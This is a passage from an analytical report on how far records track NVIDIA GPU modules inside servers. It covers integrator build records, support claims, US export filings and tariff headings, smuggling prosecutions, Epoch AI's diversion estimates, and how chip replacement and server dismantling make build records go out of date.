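Module serial numbers often reappear in records when a module fails. If M-5, the fifth module in server S-100, fails, the buyer opens a support case under the server's serial number and sends a diagnostic log, which usually contains the module's serial number and perhaps its UUID. The integrator sends a replacement, M-9, and returns M-5 to NVIDIA. Between them, the integrator and NVIDIA now have dated records that link S-100, M-5 and M-9.

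These records have an advantage over the build record because they were made after the sale. They can show where S-100 was a year or two later, since a technician or a courier needs an address. If a claim for S-100 arrived from a country where the integrator had never sold it, the integrator would have a reason to ask questions. If the integrator never recorded the modules in S-100, the diagnostic log from a repair may list all eight.

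Support records are thinnest where investigators need them most. A server that works properly may never lead to a claim, and warranties run out. Someone who holds a diverted server has an obvious reason to use an independent repairer instead of the manufacturer. The absence of a claim is therefore very weak evidence about where a server is. Repairs also make the original build record wrong unless someone updates it.

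### What NVIDIA can see through an integrator's order

A federal case in Georgia suggests that NVIDIA knows something about a server's buyer, at least before the sale, even though other companies hold many of the records.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China through Thailand. The men are presumed innocent. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia, alleges in *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle* that one of them ordered 750 servers from a Californian company in October 2023, for about $170 million, in the name of a Thai business. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China, which would be 4,800 chips at eight per server. The man allegedly signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards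 the order.

The server company had doubts first. When the man asked it to add the other two to an email about a compliance review, it replied that one of them had a company based in China. The server company also called it "odd" that the email included nobody from the Thai business. In early February the chipmaker did its own review and could not verify the end user in Thailand, and the purchase did not go through. A second attempt in April, in the name of another Thai company, also failed.

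CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* cites a December 2023 purchase order from the charging document for 232 servers at a total of $61,788,560, or $266,330 each. The model number matches a Super Micro machine, though Super Micro faces no charges in the case. The server company put the order on hold and refunded the money after the chipmaker's staff raised suspicions. CRN describes the April attempt as a request for 500 H100 GPUs, whereas the prosecutors' release says 500 servers. If those were eight-chip servers, the two versions differ by 3,500 chips.

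The prosecutors don't name the chipmaker, but NVIDIA told CRN that the complaint showed its due diligence process "works well" and that the men had received no GPUs from the company. On the facts alleged, this is fair, because the chipmaker checked the business that was supposed to use the servers, not just its direct customer, before the chips left.

But the review checked the customer and required no serial numbers or build records. It also depended on the order having a named end user, which a distributor buying servers for stock may not have yet. A real company with a real data centre could also pass the review and resell the servers afterwards. Gigabyte's customer in Malaysia had apparently passed a stricter test, since EconoTimes reports that the racks went there under an export licence. Gigabyte also required its customers to promise in writing not to divert servers.

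NVIDIA's review process may well stop many bad orders, but the Georgia case can't show what proportion, because it covers only orders that failed. The week before the Georgia charges became public, prosecutors charged three other men over Super Micro servers worth $2.5 billion, as CRN notes. In that case, they alleged that servers did reach China. One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

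NVIDIA is much less confident about what happens after a sale. Huang told the senators that computers containing its chips were being smuggled, and he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He said the diversion happened further along, with "our customers' customers' customer". This fits the records described above, since NVIDIA can know that M-5 went to an integrator without knowing who owns S-100.

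The same hearing showed that NVIDIA can find out more when it tries. It had investigated shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed would not let NVIDIA's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, and NVIDIA's general counsel then stopped sales to it. The customer's refusal, rather than the supply chain, kept NVIDIA from learning where those boxes were, and the refusal was itself a warning sign. Huang said NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, and both companies deny wrongdoing.

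NVIDIA has also called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That claim is hard to reconcile with Huang's testimony. NVIDIA could estimate the scale of smuggling without tracing individual chips, for instance from the sales of suspicious customers, but the estimate must be rough if the company can't follow its chips past the second or third buyer.

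NVIDIA's and an integrator's liability after a resale depends on what they knew. If a support claim arrives from the wrong country, a company with good records has a warning sign that it must investigate, while a company with poor records may never notice. The ban on deliberate ignorance limits the advantage of keeping poor records, but it does not require anyone to collect module numbers. BIS can fine foreign resellers on its own authority, but a criminal case may require extradition.

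On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data-centre GPUs must prove where the hardware is, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports. The rule applies even to customers that bought their servers from an integrator or a reseller. It does not clearly cover S-100 while the server is in a distributor's warehouse, or after a sale to a company that uses the chips privately and does not rent them out.

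## What export filings, customs records and buyers' inventories say about the chips inside

NVIDIA chose to impose that requirement and can drop it, whereas export filings and customs declarations are compulsory. Governments hold huge numbers of these records, so they are a reasonable place for an investigator to start looking for M-5, the fifth module in server S-100. Under US law, the export status of S-100 depends on the chips inside it, but customs forms are much older than the chip controls and describe cargo rather than components.

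### How a server takes its export status from its chips

US export rules give each type of controlled product an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Chips such as the H100 fall under 3A090, and computers, circuit boards and components that contain them fall under 4A090. The current performance limits date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023).

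Both classifications depend mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second at its peak, in trillions. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) doubles it because each step is two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip has different speeds at different bit lengths, and its TPP is the highest result. NVIDIA rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and already counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so the figure isn't doubled again and the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

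The stricter tier, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with a "performance density" (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. The lower threshold covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A second tier, 3A090.b, covers some less powerful chips. The A100, with a TPP of 4,992, narrowly exceeds the 4,800 threshold. The H20, which NVIDIA designed for China, has a TPP of 2,368. The second tier starts at 2,400 for a die of its size, so the H20 needed no licence until April 2025.

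A computer belongs in 4A090 if any one of its chips reaches the limits in 3A090. The number of chips and their combined performance don't matter. The ready-made Lenovo server for Mexico, with its single L40S card, is in the same class as a server with eight H100s, because the L40S's TPP of about 5,900 reaches the limits. A server with eight H20s stays outside 4A090, even though their combined TPP of about 18,900 is higher than that of one H100. An exporter therefore has to know the type of chip in a server to classify it, but not the number of chips or their serial numbers.

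Many servers also have encryption functions that put them in a different class, such as 5A992. The rules add the suffix ".z" to the class if the server contains chips at the 3A090 level, so two similar servers can be exported under different codes.

Whether a controlled server needs a licence depends on where it is going and who is buying it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The requirement also applies to reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and to transfers within a country. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements.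 The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that a buyer with its headquarters or parent company in China needs a licence wherever it is located, a requirement that dates from November 2023.

The November rule also sets a limit for whole data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know the goods will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The number of chips does matter for this limit. About 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, reach it. B200s, from the later Blackwell generation, are about two and a half times as fast by this measure, so 38 servers would be enough. A data-centre operator that knew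 only that it had 60 servers could not tell whether it was over the limit.

### What a US export filing contains

A company that exports servers from the United States normally has to submit Electronic Export Information, which the Census Bureau uses for trade statistics and BIS uses for export control. The eCFR regulation *Electronic Export Information data elements* lists 28 mandatory fields. The table groups these fields, along with some that apply only to certain shipments, and compares them with the US import declaration, which is the entry summary on US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) Form 7501.

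| Subject | Export filing | Import declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Exporter and contact person, foreign consignee and its type of business, whether the two are related | Importer, consignee, manufacturer, whether buyer and seller are related |
| Journey | Date, address and state of origin, port, carrier, means of transport, destination country | Dates, country of origin, exporting country, carrier, ports |
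| Goods | Ten-digit commodity number, description, domestic or foreign origin, whether hazardous | Ten-digit tariff number, description |
| Amount | Quantity and unit, shipping weight, value | Net quantity in tariff units, gross weight, value |
| Legal status | Licence code, plus the licence number and ECCN where they apply | Rates and amounts of duty, tax and fees |
| References | Shipment reference number, line number | Entry number, line number |

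None of the export filing's 28 mandatory fields is for a product's serial number. The shipment reference number identifies the filing in the filer's own system, and the line number identifies a row in the filing. For the order that includes S-100, the quantity would be 20, because servers are counted by the machine. The 160 chips would appear only if the exporter chose to mention them in the description.

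According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities*, an exporter with a licence must copy the item description from the licence exactly, so the licence can add only as much detail as it contains. If the licence is for "servers with eight H100s", the filing must use the same words. For the ".z" goods, the exporter must also put ".z" at the start of the description. No other filing rule singles out advanced chips inside other products. An official can tell from the mark that a server contains at least one such chip, but not which model or how many.

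The field for the foreign recipient also may not identify the end user. When the buyer is a reseller and the exporter doesn't know the end user, the exporter correctly names the reseller as the "ultimate consignee". The regulation advises special care before naming Singapore, among other places, as the final destination, because US goods often pass through it. But exporters only have to report what they know at the time of export, so the filing for S-100 could accurately name a distributor's warehouse.

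Many of the relevant shipments never involve a US filing. If an integrator builds S-100 in Taiwan and ships it to Malaysia, the integrator may need a US licence for the technology inside, but nobody submits Electronic Export Information because the server doesn't leave a US port. The main government records are the Taiwanese export declaration and the Malaysian import declaration.

### The comparison with firearms

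US exporters report serial numbers for some goods. For certain firearms, the export filing must give the manufacturer, model, calibre and serial number of each item. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's baggage rules, a traveller who takes such a gun abroad must provide the same details on a customs form. The filing system also has a field for the vehicle identification number of a used car, so the system can record identification numbers for individual items when a rule requires them.

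The firearms rule, though, covers only temporary exports, such as a rifle taken abroad for a competition, and exports for which BIS has made serial numbers a condition of the licence. A permanent sale of a thousand rifles doesn't automatically come under it. This is probably because serial numbers let officials check that the same guns come back, and sold guns aren't supposed to return.

For chips, the more useful precedent is the licence condition. BIS could attach a similar condition to licences for Malaysia or Singapore, requiring the exporter to obtain the 160 module serial numbers from the integrator's build record. This would be a modest burden for a company that had already recorded them, but expensive for a distributor with 20 sealed crates. The resulting list would show the modules as they left the factory, and nobody would be required to update it.

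### Tariff headings for chips, boards and servers

Customs officers classify goods by tariff code. Most countries share the first six digits of these codes, which makes trade records roughly comparable across countries. The table shows how eight H100s would normally be classified at each stage of assembly, though classification can depend on the details of the product.

| Goods | Usual tariff heading | Export class | Units declared | Accelerator chips |
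|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight loose chips | 8542.31, processors and controllers | 3A090 | 8 | 8 |
| Eight loose modules | 8473.30, parts and accessories of computers | 4A090 | 8 | 8 |
| One baseboard with eight modules | 8473.30 | 4A090 | 1 | 8 |
| One complete server | 8471.50, processing units | 4A090, or a ".z" class | 1 | 8 |

The legal classes and the tariff headings divide the goods differently. Heading 8471.50 includes ordinary office servers with no accelerator chips, and 8473.30 includes both cheap computer parts and a baseboard that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Counting the units under 8542.31 would miss nearly all AI chips, since H100s are seldom shipped as loose chips.

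The import declaration, CBP's *Entry Summary (Form 7501)*, gives the quantity in the unit set by the tariff and has no general field for a serial number. An importer may attach a packing list with chassis numbers, but that is a commercial document.

Two US measures from January 2026 require more information about the chips. The first is a presidential proclamation that put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips and products containing them. It defines the chips by their TPP and memory bandwidth, and its exemptions include chips for US data centres. Server importers now have to find out whether the chips inside fall within those ranges, which the ordinary heading for servers never required. But the tariff depends on the chip's model and the value of the goods, so a serial number wouldn't help calculate it. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that US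 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since said a broader semiconductor tariff is planned, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States.

The second measure concerns exports to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers licences for some chips on conditions that include an outside laboratory's review of every shipment and a volume cap of 50% of what the exporter ships to US customers. The laboratory must confirm that the goods have the declared performance, which requires the actual hardware, so it could easily record module serial numbers at the same time. The volume cap requires only a reliable total. The controls are therefore strictest about a shipment's contents when the chips are going to China lawfully, while a server going to a distributor in a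 third country gets no such examination.

### Duties to keep records and duties to count

US rules generally require companies to keep their records of an export for five years, including invoices, contracts, correspondence and the filing itself. If S-100's invoice lists one server without identifying the chips inside, the company complies by keeping that invoice as it is.

The inventory logs of Data Center Validated End Users are the exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created this status to make exports to approved data centres in certain countries quicker and more reliable. An operator agrees to count its equipment in return for easier imports. The weakness is that this collects the most information from operators that volunteer for scrutiny. A company that intends to resell its servers has good reason to apply for ordinary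 licences instead, or to buy through somebody else.

The government demands the most detail about chips before they are mounted on a module, and much less once they are inside a finished product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip factories to vet new chip designers and to report on sales to newer customers who may pose a higher risk. As Morrison Foerster explains, these factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a 3A090.a product meant for data centres, unless the designer or the packaging company can overcome the presumption in one of a few ways. The November 2026 rule removed some of those ways. No comparable presumption applies to a crate marked "server".

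### Three cases in which the contents were in doubt

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the final users. Dell and Super Micro had supplied a large number of servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, said in March that the servers might contain NVIDIA chips and that the government did not know for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination. Singapore asked the United States and Malaysia for help, including in determining whether the servers held items under US export control.

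Singapore's police knew who had sold the servers, who had bought them and which country they had gone to next. That was enough to bring fraud charges, because the alleged offence was lying to the supplier, regardless of which chips the servers contained. To establish from records alone whether anyone had broken US export rules, investigators would also need the suppliers' configuration lists.

Prosecutors valued the transactions at $390 million. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, has two entries that add up to the same amount: $250 million for a company called Aperia and $140 million for Li Ming, one of the accused. It counts these as about 10,000 and 5,600 chips, or $25,000 per chip. The 2023 purchase order in the Georgia case came to $266,330 per server, or about $33,300 per chip if each server had eight. At that price, $390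 million would buy about 11,700 chips instead of 15,600. These figures are also allegations, and converting them to chip counts doesn't make them more certain.

Researchers outside government also can't see US export filings, which are confidential under the eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, so they use other countries' records. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, published a study based on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

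The average shipment was worth $268,000, almost exactly the price of one server in the Georgia purchase order. If each shipment was a single eight-chip server, the 50 shipments contained 400 chips. If they contained separate cards at about $30,000 per chip, the price implied by the university contracts, there were about 440 chips. The similar totals are reassuring but may be a coincidence, since there could have been one large shipment and many small ones, and older chips would have cost less.

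The totals are small next to the billions of dollars in the criminal cases, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the trade. It counted only chips named in the documents. The universities bought the chips as one item among many in contracts worth millions of dollars. A contract or customs line for "one AI server" would have added nothing to the count, even if the server held eight H100s. The method is good at showing that a route exists, but it can't measure how many chips move along it.

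In the third case, the description on the paperwork was false. Hao Global, a Houston-area company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to the US Department of Justice, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping papers that misclassified the goods. In the same investigation, prosecutors alleged that people working with another man had replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented company, and that the papers described the goods as generic computer parts.

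More data fields would have done little here, because a person who invents a manufacturer can also invent a serial number. An official could detect a false number by checking it with NVIDIA, which would have no record of it. But the check would have to happen before the goods left, and the rules would have to require a serial number even for goods described as generic parts.

The Houston case also shows the risk of estimating chip counts from dollar values. At $25,000 to $33,300 each, $160 million would buy between 4,800 and 6,400 chips. Epoch AI counts only 1,776, the number of H100s believed to have reached China according to the plea agreement. Both figures can be right, because the $160 million includes attempted exports and H200s. An analyst with only the dollar figure would have overestimated the number of chips that arrived by a factor of about three.

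### From a customs line to a number of chips

Suppose an analyst has one line of a customs record for the order that includes S-100. The line lists the tariff heading for processing units, the description "servers", a quantity of 20, a value of $5.4 million and a shipping weight of 3,400 kilograms.

The 20 units could contain anywhere from zero accelerator chips, if they are ordinary servers, to 1,440, if each "server" is a rack with 72. The weight rules out racks, because each unit weighs 170 kilograms with its packaging and an NVL72 rack weighs more than a tonne. That weight is about right for a large eight-chip server, so the range narrows to 0 to 160 chips, leaving aside the rare sixteen-chip machines of the A100 generation.

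If the record also includes an export class of 4A090 or a ".z" mark, every server of that class has at least one controlled chip, so the minimum rises to 20. Many countries' trade data don't include this field.

The value helps more. At $270,000 per server, eight chips would cost $33,750 each, including their share of the rest of the machine, which is close to the Georgia price. Four chips would cost $67,500 each, which is high for a first sale but possible after a reseller's markup. A careful analyst might therefore report 80 to 160 chips, with 160 the most likely. The estimate depends on the invoice being honest and on knowing what other buyers paid at about the same time.

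If the chip model is also unknown, the computing power is less certain than the chip count. By Epoch AI's measure, 160 H100s are 160 "H100-equivalents", while 160 B200s would be about 400. The price in this example makes B200s unlikely, but if the record gave no value, nothing in it would rule them out or make them less likely. Adding "H100" to the description would remove most of the uncertainty in the calculation.

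### How much of Epoch AI's range comes from such conversions

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts with known cases of diversion and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

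The first calculation depends on how money and machines are converted into chips. Epoch AI's table of alleged cases adds up to about 157,000 chips, and more than 90% of them come from four entries that appear to be based on sums of money or counts of machines. In the largest entry, $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers is counted as about 80,000 chips, or $31,250 per chip. At the prices used above, the same servers would contain 100,000 chips (at $25,000 each) or 75,000 (at $33,300 each).

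The type of chip makes a bigger difference to the estimate. Epoch AI assumes that half of the Super Micro chips were B200s, which turns 80,000 chips into 141,000 H100-equivalents. The figure would be 80,000 if all of them were H100s and about 200,000 if all were B200s. Build records, or even configuration lists, would show the actual mix.

Even so, such conversions probably account for only a small part of the width of these estimates. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips runs from 211,000 to 1.09 million, a 5.1-fold range. In H100-equivalents the range is 5.4-fold, so uncertainty about the mix of chips adds very little. The grey-market calculation starts with chips per seller and mostly avoids converting servers or money into chips, but its range is wider, a tenfold spread from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

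Epoch AI attributes most of the uncertainty in the diversion figures to the share of smuggling that anyone has detected, which it puts between 10% and 80%, though a footnote gives 60% as the upper limit. The 10% to 80% range alone could change the total by a factor of eight. It is also unclear how many of the diverted goods reached China. For the Super Micro case, Epoch AI allows for $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of servers, a factor of two, while the plausible prices above differ by only a third. Prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million worth of servers arrived in China.

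Conversion errors could matter more in the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based customer whose boxed servers NVIDIA could not inspect. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA had catalogued servers and racks "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs" at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 possibly missing chips is the difference between these two numbers. If each were wrong by 5% in opposite directions, the difference would change by about 11,000 chips, more than a fifth. Epoch AI allows for anything between zero and 50,000 chips having gone to China. Comparing the serial numbers of the modules NVIDIA shipped with those in the catalogued machines would show which modules were unaccounted for, but not where they had gone.

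## How swapping and dismantling make server records wrong

Comparing a list of shipped modules with the modules in a data centre gives a clear answer only if somebody has recorded any changes made in between. Technicians replace faulty modules, and owners resell, split up and rebuild servers. Most of this work leaves the serial number on the chassis unchanged. A build record describes a server on the day it left the factory, so it becomes less accurate as the machine ages, even if everyone is honest.

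### Why the parts come out

The servers in the Georgia purchase order cost about $266,000 each. When one of a server's eight chips fails, replacing its module is much cheaper than replacing the machine, and it returns the other seven to use sooner. Manufacturers therefore put modules in sockets and publish instructions for changing them. In the H100 server that Dell describes, four screws hold each module, and the GPU and its heatsink lift off the baseboard as one part. Lenovo's *Remove an H100 GPU* calls for a special jig and a screwdriver that limits the turning force, but this delicate job is routine for a trained technician.

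Server makers expect customers to need such repairs more than once. For a liquid-cooled server, Lenovo's *Remove the H100 GPU baseboard* recommends keeping the reusable service kit at the data centre for future replacements. Other server parts can also be replaced, and NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Service Manual* has procedures for fans, power supplies, drives, memory and network cards.

Lenovo's table of sockets confirms that module IDs belong to positions, so in server S-100 the replacement M-9 would have the same ID, 5, as the failed M-5. The server's management controller calls the same socket "slot 17", which is a likely source of mistakes in repair notes. Without the table, a reader couldn't make sense of a note that a technician "replaced GPU 17" in an eight-GPU server.

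### One module, a baseboard or the whole machine

Replacing one module changes three of the 27 numbers in the standing example. It can also make a second server's record wrong if NVIDIA repairs M-5 and the integrator later uses it as a spare for another customer, because that customer's server has a build record that never listed M-5.

Replacing a server's baseboard can change all eight GPUs or none, depending on the procedure. Dell tells technicians replacing the baseboard in an A100 server not to remove any GPUs from the old board, which suggests that all eight leave with it and eight others arrive with the new one. For an air-cooled H100 server, Lenovo's *Remove the H100 GPU baseboard* has the technician remove all the GPUs first, so the same eight can go onto the new board. A support record reading "baseboard replaced" could therefore describe either outcome. If the technician puts the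 original GPUs back in different sockets, a record of which serial number is in which socket becomes wrong, even though the list of eight serial numbers is still correct.

The third kind of event is taking a system apart and rebuilding it elsewhere. An owner might do this for an ordinary reason, such as reusing good modules from a server with a damaged chassis. The chips then keep their own numbers but get a new server serial number.

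| Event | Numbers that change, out of 27 | What someone with S-100's original build record would find |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one module | 3 | The chassis label matches, but one module isn't on the list |
| Replacing the baseboard and keeping the modules | 1 | All eight modules match, but the baseboard doesn't |
| Replacing the baseboard and its modules together | 25 | The chassis label matches, but nothing on the baseboard does |
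| Moving the baseboard and modules to another chassis | 2 | The label is unfamiliar, but the baseboard and all eight modules match |

The chassis label is least useful in the last two cases, where it either matches a server whose chips have been replaced or fails to match one that still has all its original chips. A list of module numbers would resolve both cases, but it would not show why the change was made, because a legitimate repair and an illegal sale can leave the same mismatch.

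### How often operators replace chips

The most useful public figures come from Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke et al., 2025) covers Delta's 448 A100s over 895 days and its 608 H100s over 146 days. The operators replaced four A100s that failed to start and two H100s with memory faults.

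Multiplying the number of chips by the time gives about 1,100 chip-years for the A100s and 243 for the H100s. Six replacements in roughly 1,340 chip-years is 0.45% a year. Avellar and Grunewald use this rate, which they express as about nine replacements a year for every 2,000 chips, to argue that owners could send randomly chosen chips to inspectors without much extra disruption, since data centres already have processes for swapping chips.

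With only six replacements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16% to 0.97%, assuming replacements occur at random. The H100 rate was 0.8% and the A100 rate was 0.36%, but with just two H100 replacements, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The rate is low partly because most faults don't require a new chip. Delta's A100s logged 14,821 critical errors in the same period as those four replacements. Restarting the GPU or the server usually clears an error. The chips can also repair some memory faults by replacing a faulty row of memory with a spare one after a reset. Operators replace a chip when resets no longer work or when it keeps producing the same fault.

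A commercial AI data centre may replace chips more often than Delta does. Delta's A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and its H100s 41%, while companies that train large models try to keep their chips busy almost constantly. Delta's H100s are also part of the GH200, a single module that combines the GPU with a central processor, whereas the standing example uses separate modules.

Larger and newer fleets produce more data, but most of it concerns failures rather than replacements. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a paper from Meta, reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a training job with about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is roughly 10% per GPU per year. Faults in the GPUs' memory, computing circuits and temperature control caused just under a third of the interruptions. If each of those had led to a replacement, the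 replacement rate would have been about 3.3% a year. The real rate is probably lower because a restart clears many faults. However, this count leaves out chips that failed tests outside the job.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a still newer fleet of 504 B200s in 63 servers over 55 days. It classifies the fault codes the GPU driver reported, which is useful for restarting a job but doesn't give a replacement rate. It also cites an earlier Meta job on up to 16,384 H100s that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about 17 per 100 GPUs per year from all causes.

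Old chips can fail much more often. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, the generation before the A100. Eight of them (6.25%) had hardware failures in a year of continuous use. The operators had planned for failures by installing 10% more capacity than they needed. The rate may not apply to new H100s, but it is a reasonable warning about chips that pass to a second or third owner, when their records are also likely to be least complete.

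*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an even higher figure from IBM, whose AI systems had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures that the vendor had to repair. This figure covers hardware in general, so it can't be used as a replacement rate for accelerator chips, but it does indicate how often someone might have to open a machine.

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta tracks a "hardware-swap rate" for its AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. A company has to record its swaps to calculate this rate, so large operators may already have much of the information needed to keep their build records up to date.

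### How quickly a build record goes out of date

A replacement rate for chips can be turned into an error rate for servers. Let p be the chance that an operator replaces a given chip within a year. The chance that the original chip is still there after one year is 1 − p, and after t years it is (1 − p)^t. For a system with n chips, all n originals must still be there for the build record to be right, and the chance of that is (1 − p)^(nt). The share of systems whose record is wrong is therefore:

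share wrong = 1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

With p = 0.45%, the record is wrong for 3.5% of eight-chip servers after one year and 13% after four. For 72-chip racks, it is wrong for 28% after one year. The table shows the results at higher rates. Of these, 1% is close to the top of the plausible range for Delta, 3.3% is the rate if every GPU fault in Meta's job led to a replacement, and 6.25% is the failure rate of the second-hand V100s.

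| Yearly replacement rate | 8 chips, 1 year | 8 chips, 4 years | 72 chips, 1 year | 72 chips, 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 3.5% | 13% | 28% | 73% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 28% | 52% | 94% |
| 3.3% | 24% | 66% | 91% | over 99% |
| 6.25% | 40% | 87% | 99% | over 99% |

The formula assumes that nobody updates the record, that the rate stays the same from year to year, and that replacements are independent, meaning that replacing one chip doesn't change the chance that another will need replacing. Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Chips in one server share a power supply and a cooling system, and a single baseboard replacement can replace all eight chips. Cui and colleagues also found that 42% of faults in the links between A100 GPUs affected more than one GPU.

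When replacements cluster in this way, fewer servers have wrong records, but those records have more errors. Suppose an operator with 250 eight-chip servers replaces nine of its 2,000 chips in a year. If the replacements are independent, they will probably affect nine different servers. If eight of them come from one baseboard replacement, the nine replacements affect at most two servers. The percentages in the table are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a given replacement rate.

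The large figures for racks also depend on counting a record as wrong when even one of its 72 entries is outdated, though the other 71 are still useful. At p = 0.45%, about 1.8% of entries are out of date after four years, whether the chips are in small servers or large racks. An investigator who finds a single module and wants to know where it was first installed can very likely find the answer even in an old build record.

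An inspector is more likely to find a mismatch when checking a whole rack. After a year at the Delta rate, a data centre with 100 racks that had diverted no chips would have replaced about 32 of its 7,200 chips, and around 28 of the racks would fail a test that required every serial number to match. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of diversion. Eight mismatches in an eight-chip server are much harder to explain by separate failures. A baseboard replacement could still explain them, and the repair paperwork should show whether there was one.

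Recording the swaps prevents most of these errors. If operators log nine out of ten replacements, only the tenth makes the record wrong, and p in the formula falls to a tenth. At the Delta rate, the share of racks with a wrong record after one year drops from 28% to 3.2%. At the 3.3% rate, it drops from 91% to 21%. A rack with the higher failure rate and a good log is therefore more likely to have a correct record than a rack with the lower rate and no log.

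The log has to include the removed part as well as its replacement. An entry that adds M-9 to S-100 and deletes M-5 keeps the server's record correct, but M-5 can't be traced unless someone also records whether it went to a repair centre, a shelf of spares or a scrap dealer. An inventory organised by server has no natural place to record a module that isn't in one.

### Taking a data centre apart

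The formula describes honest repairs, but it can't predict how often owners will dismantle working servers on purpose. Deliberate dismantling could make thousands of entries wrong in a week.

The best-known report of this kind concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. According to The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*, which cites six unnamed people, the company was using several thousand Blackwell chips smuggled into China. The chips allegedly went first to data centres in countries that were allowed to buy them, where people dismantled the servers and then imported the equipment into China in pieces. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the dismantling allegedly took place after the equipment had passed inspection by server developers.

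NVIDIA said it had no evidence of such "phantom data centres" but follows up any report of possible smuggling, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. The allegation rests on anonymous sources, and none of the accounts names the data centres or the countries. If it is accurate, though, the inspectors' records may have been correct on the day of the visit, with the expected servers and chips at the right address.

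Nobody has to tell the integrator when an owner takes a server apart. The integrator's records would still show a completed delivery, and customs records would show a lawful import. A further shipment to China would require a licence, but a smuggler wouldn't apply for one.

An investigator's ability to trace dismantled servers depends on which parts travelled together. According to The Decoder, dealers reassembled the systems at Chinese facilities. If they reused the original chassis, the server serial numbers would lead back to the original sale, as Gigabyte's did in the Shanghai case. If they put the baseboards into new chassis, only the baseboard and module numbers would help, and the investigator would need the integrator's build records to use them. Replacements gradually make a build record less accurate, but the record becomes more valuable when a server is dismantled because it may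 be the only link between a chip in one country and a sale in another.

### The argument from size and weight

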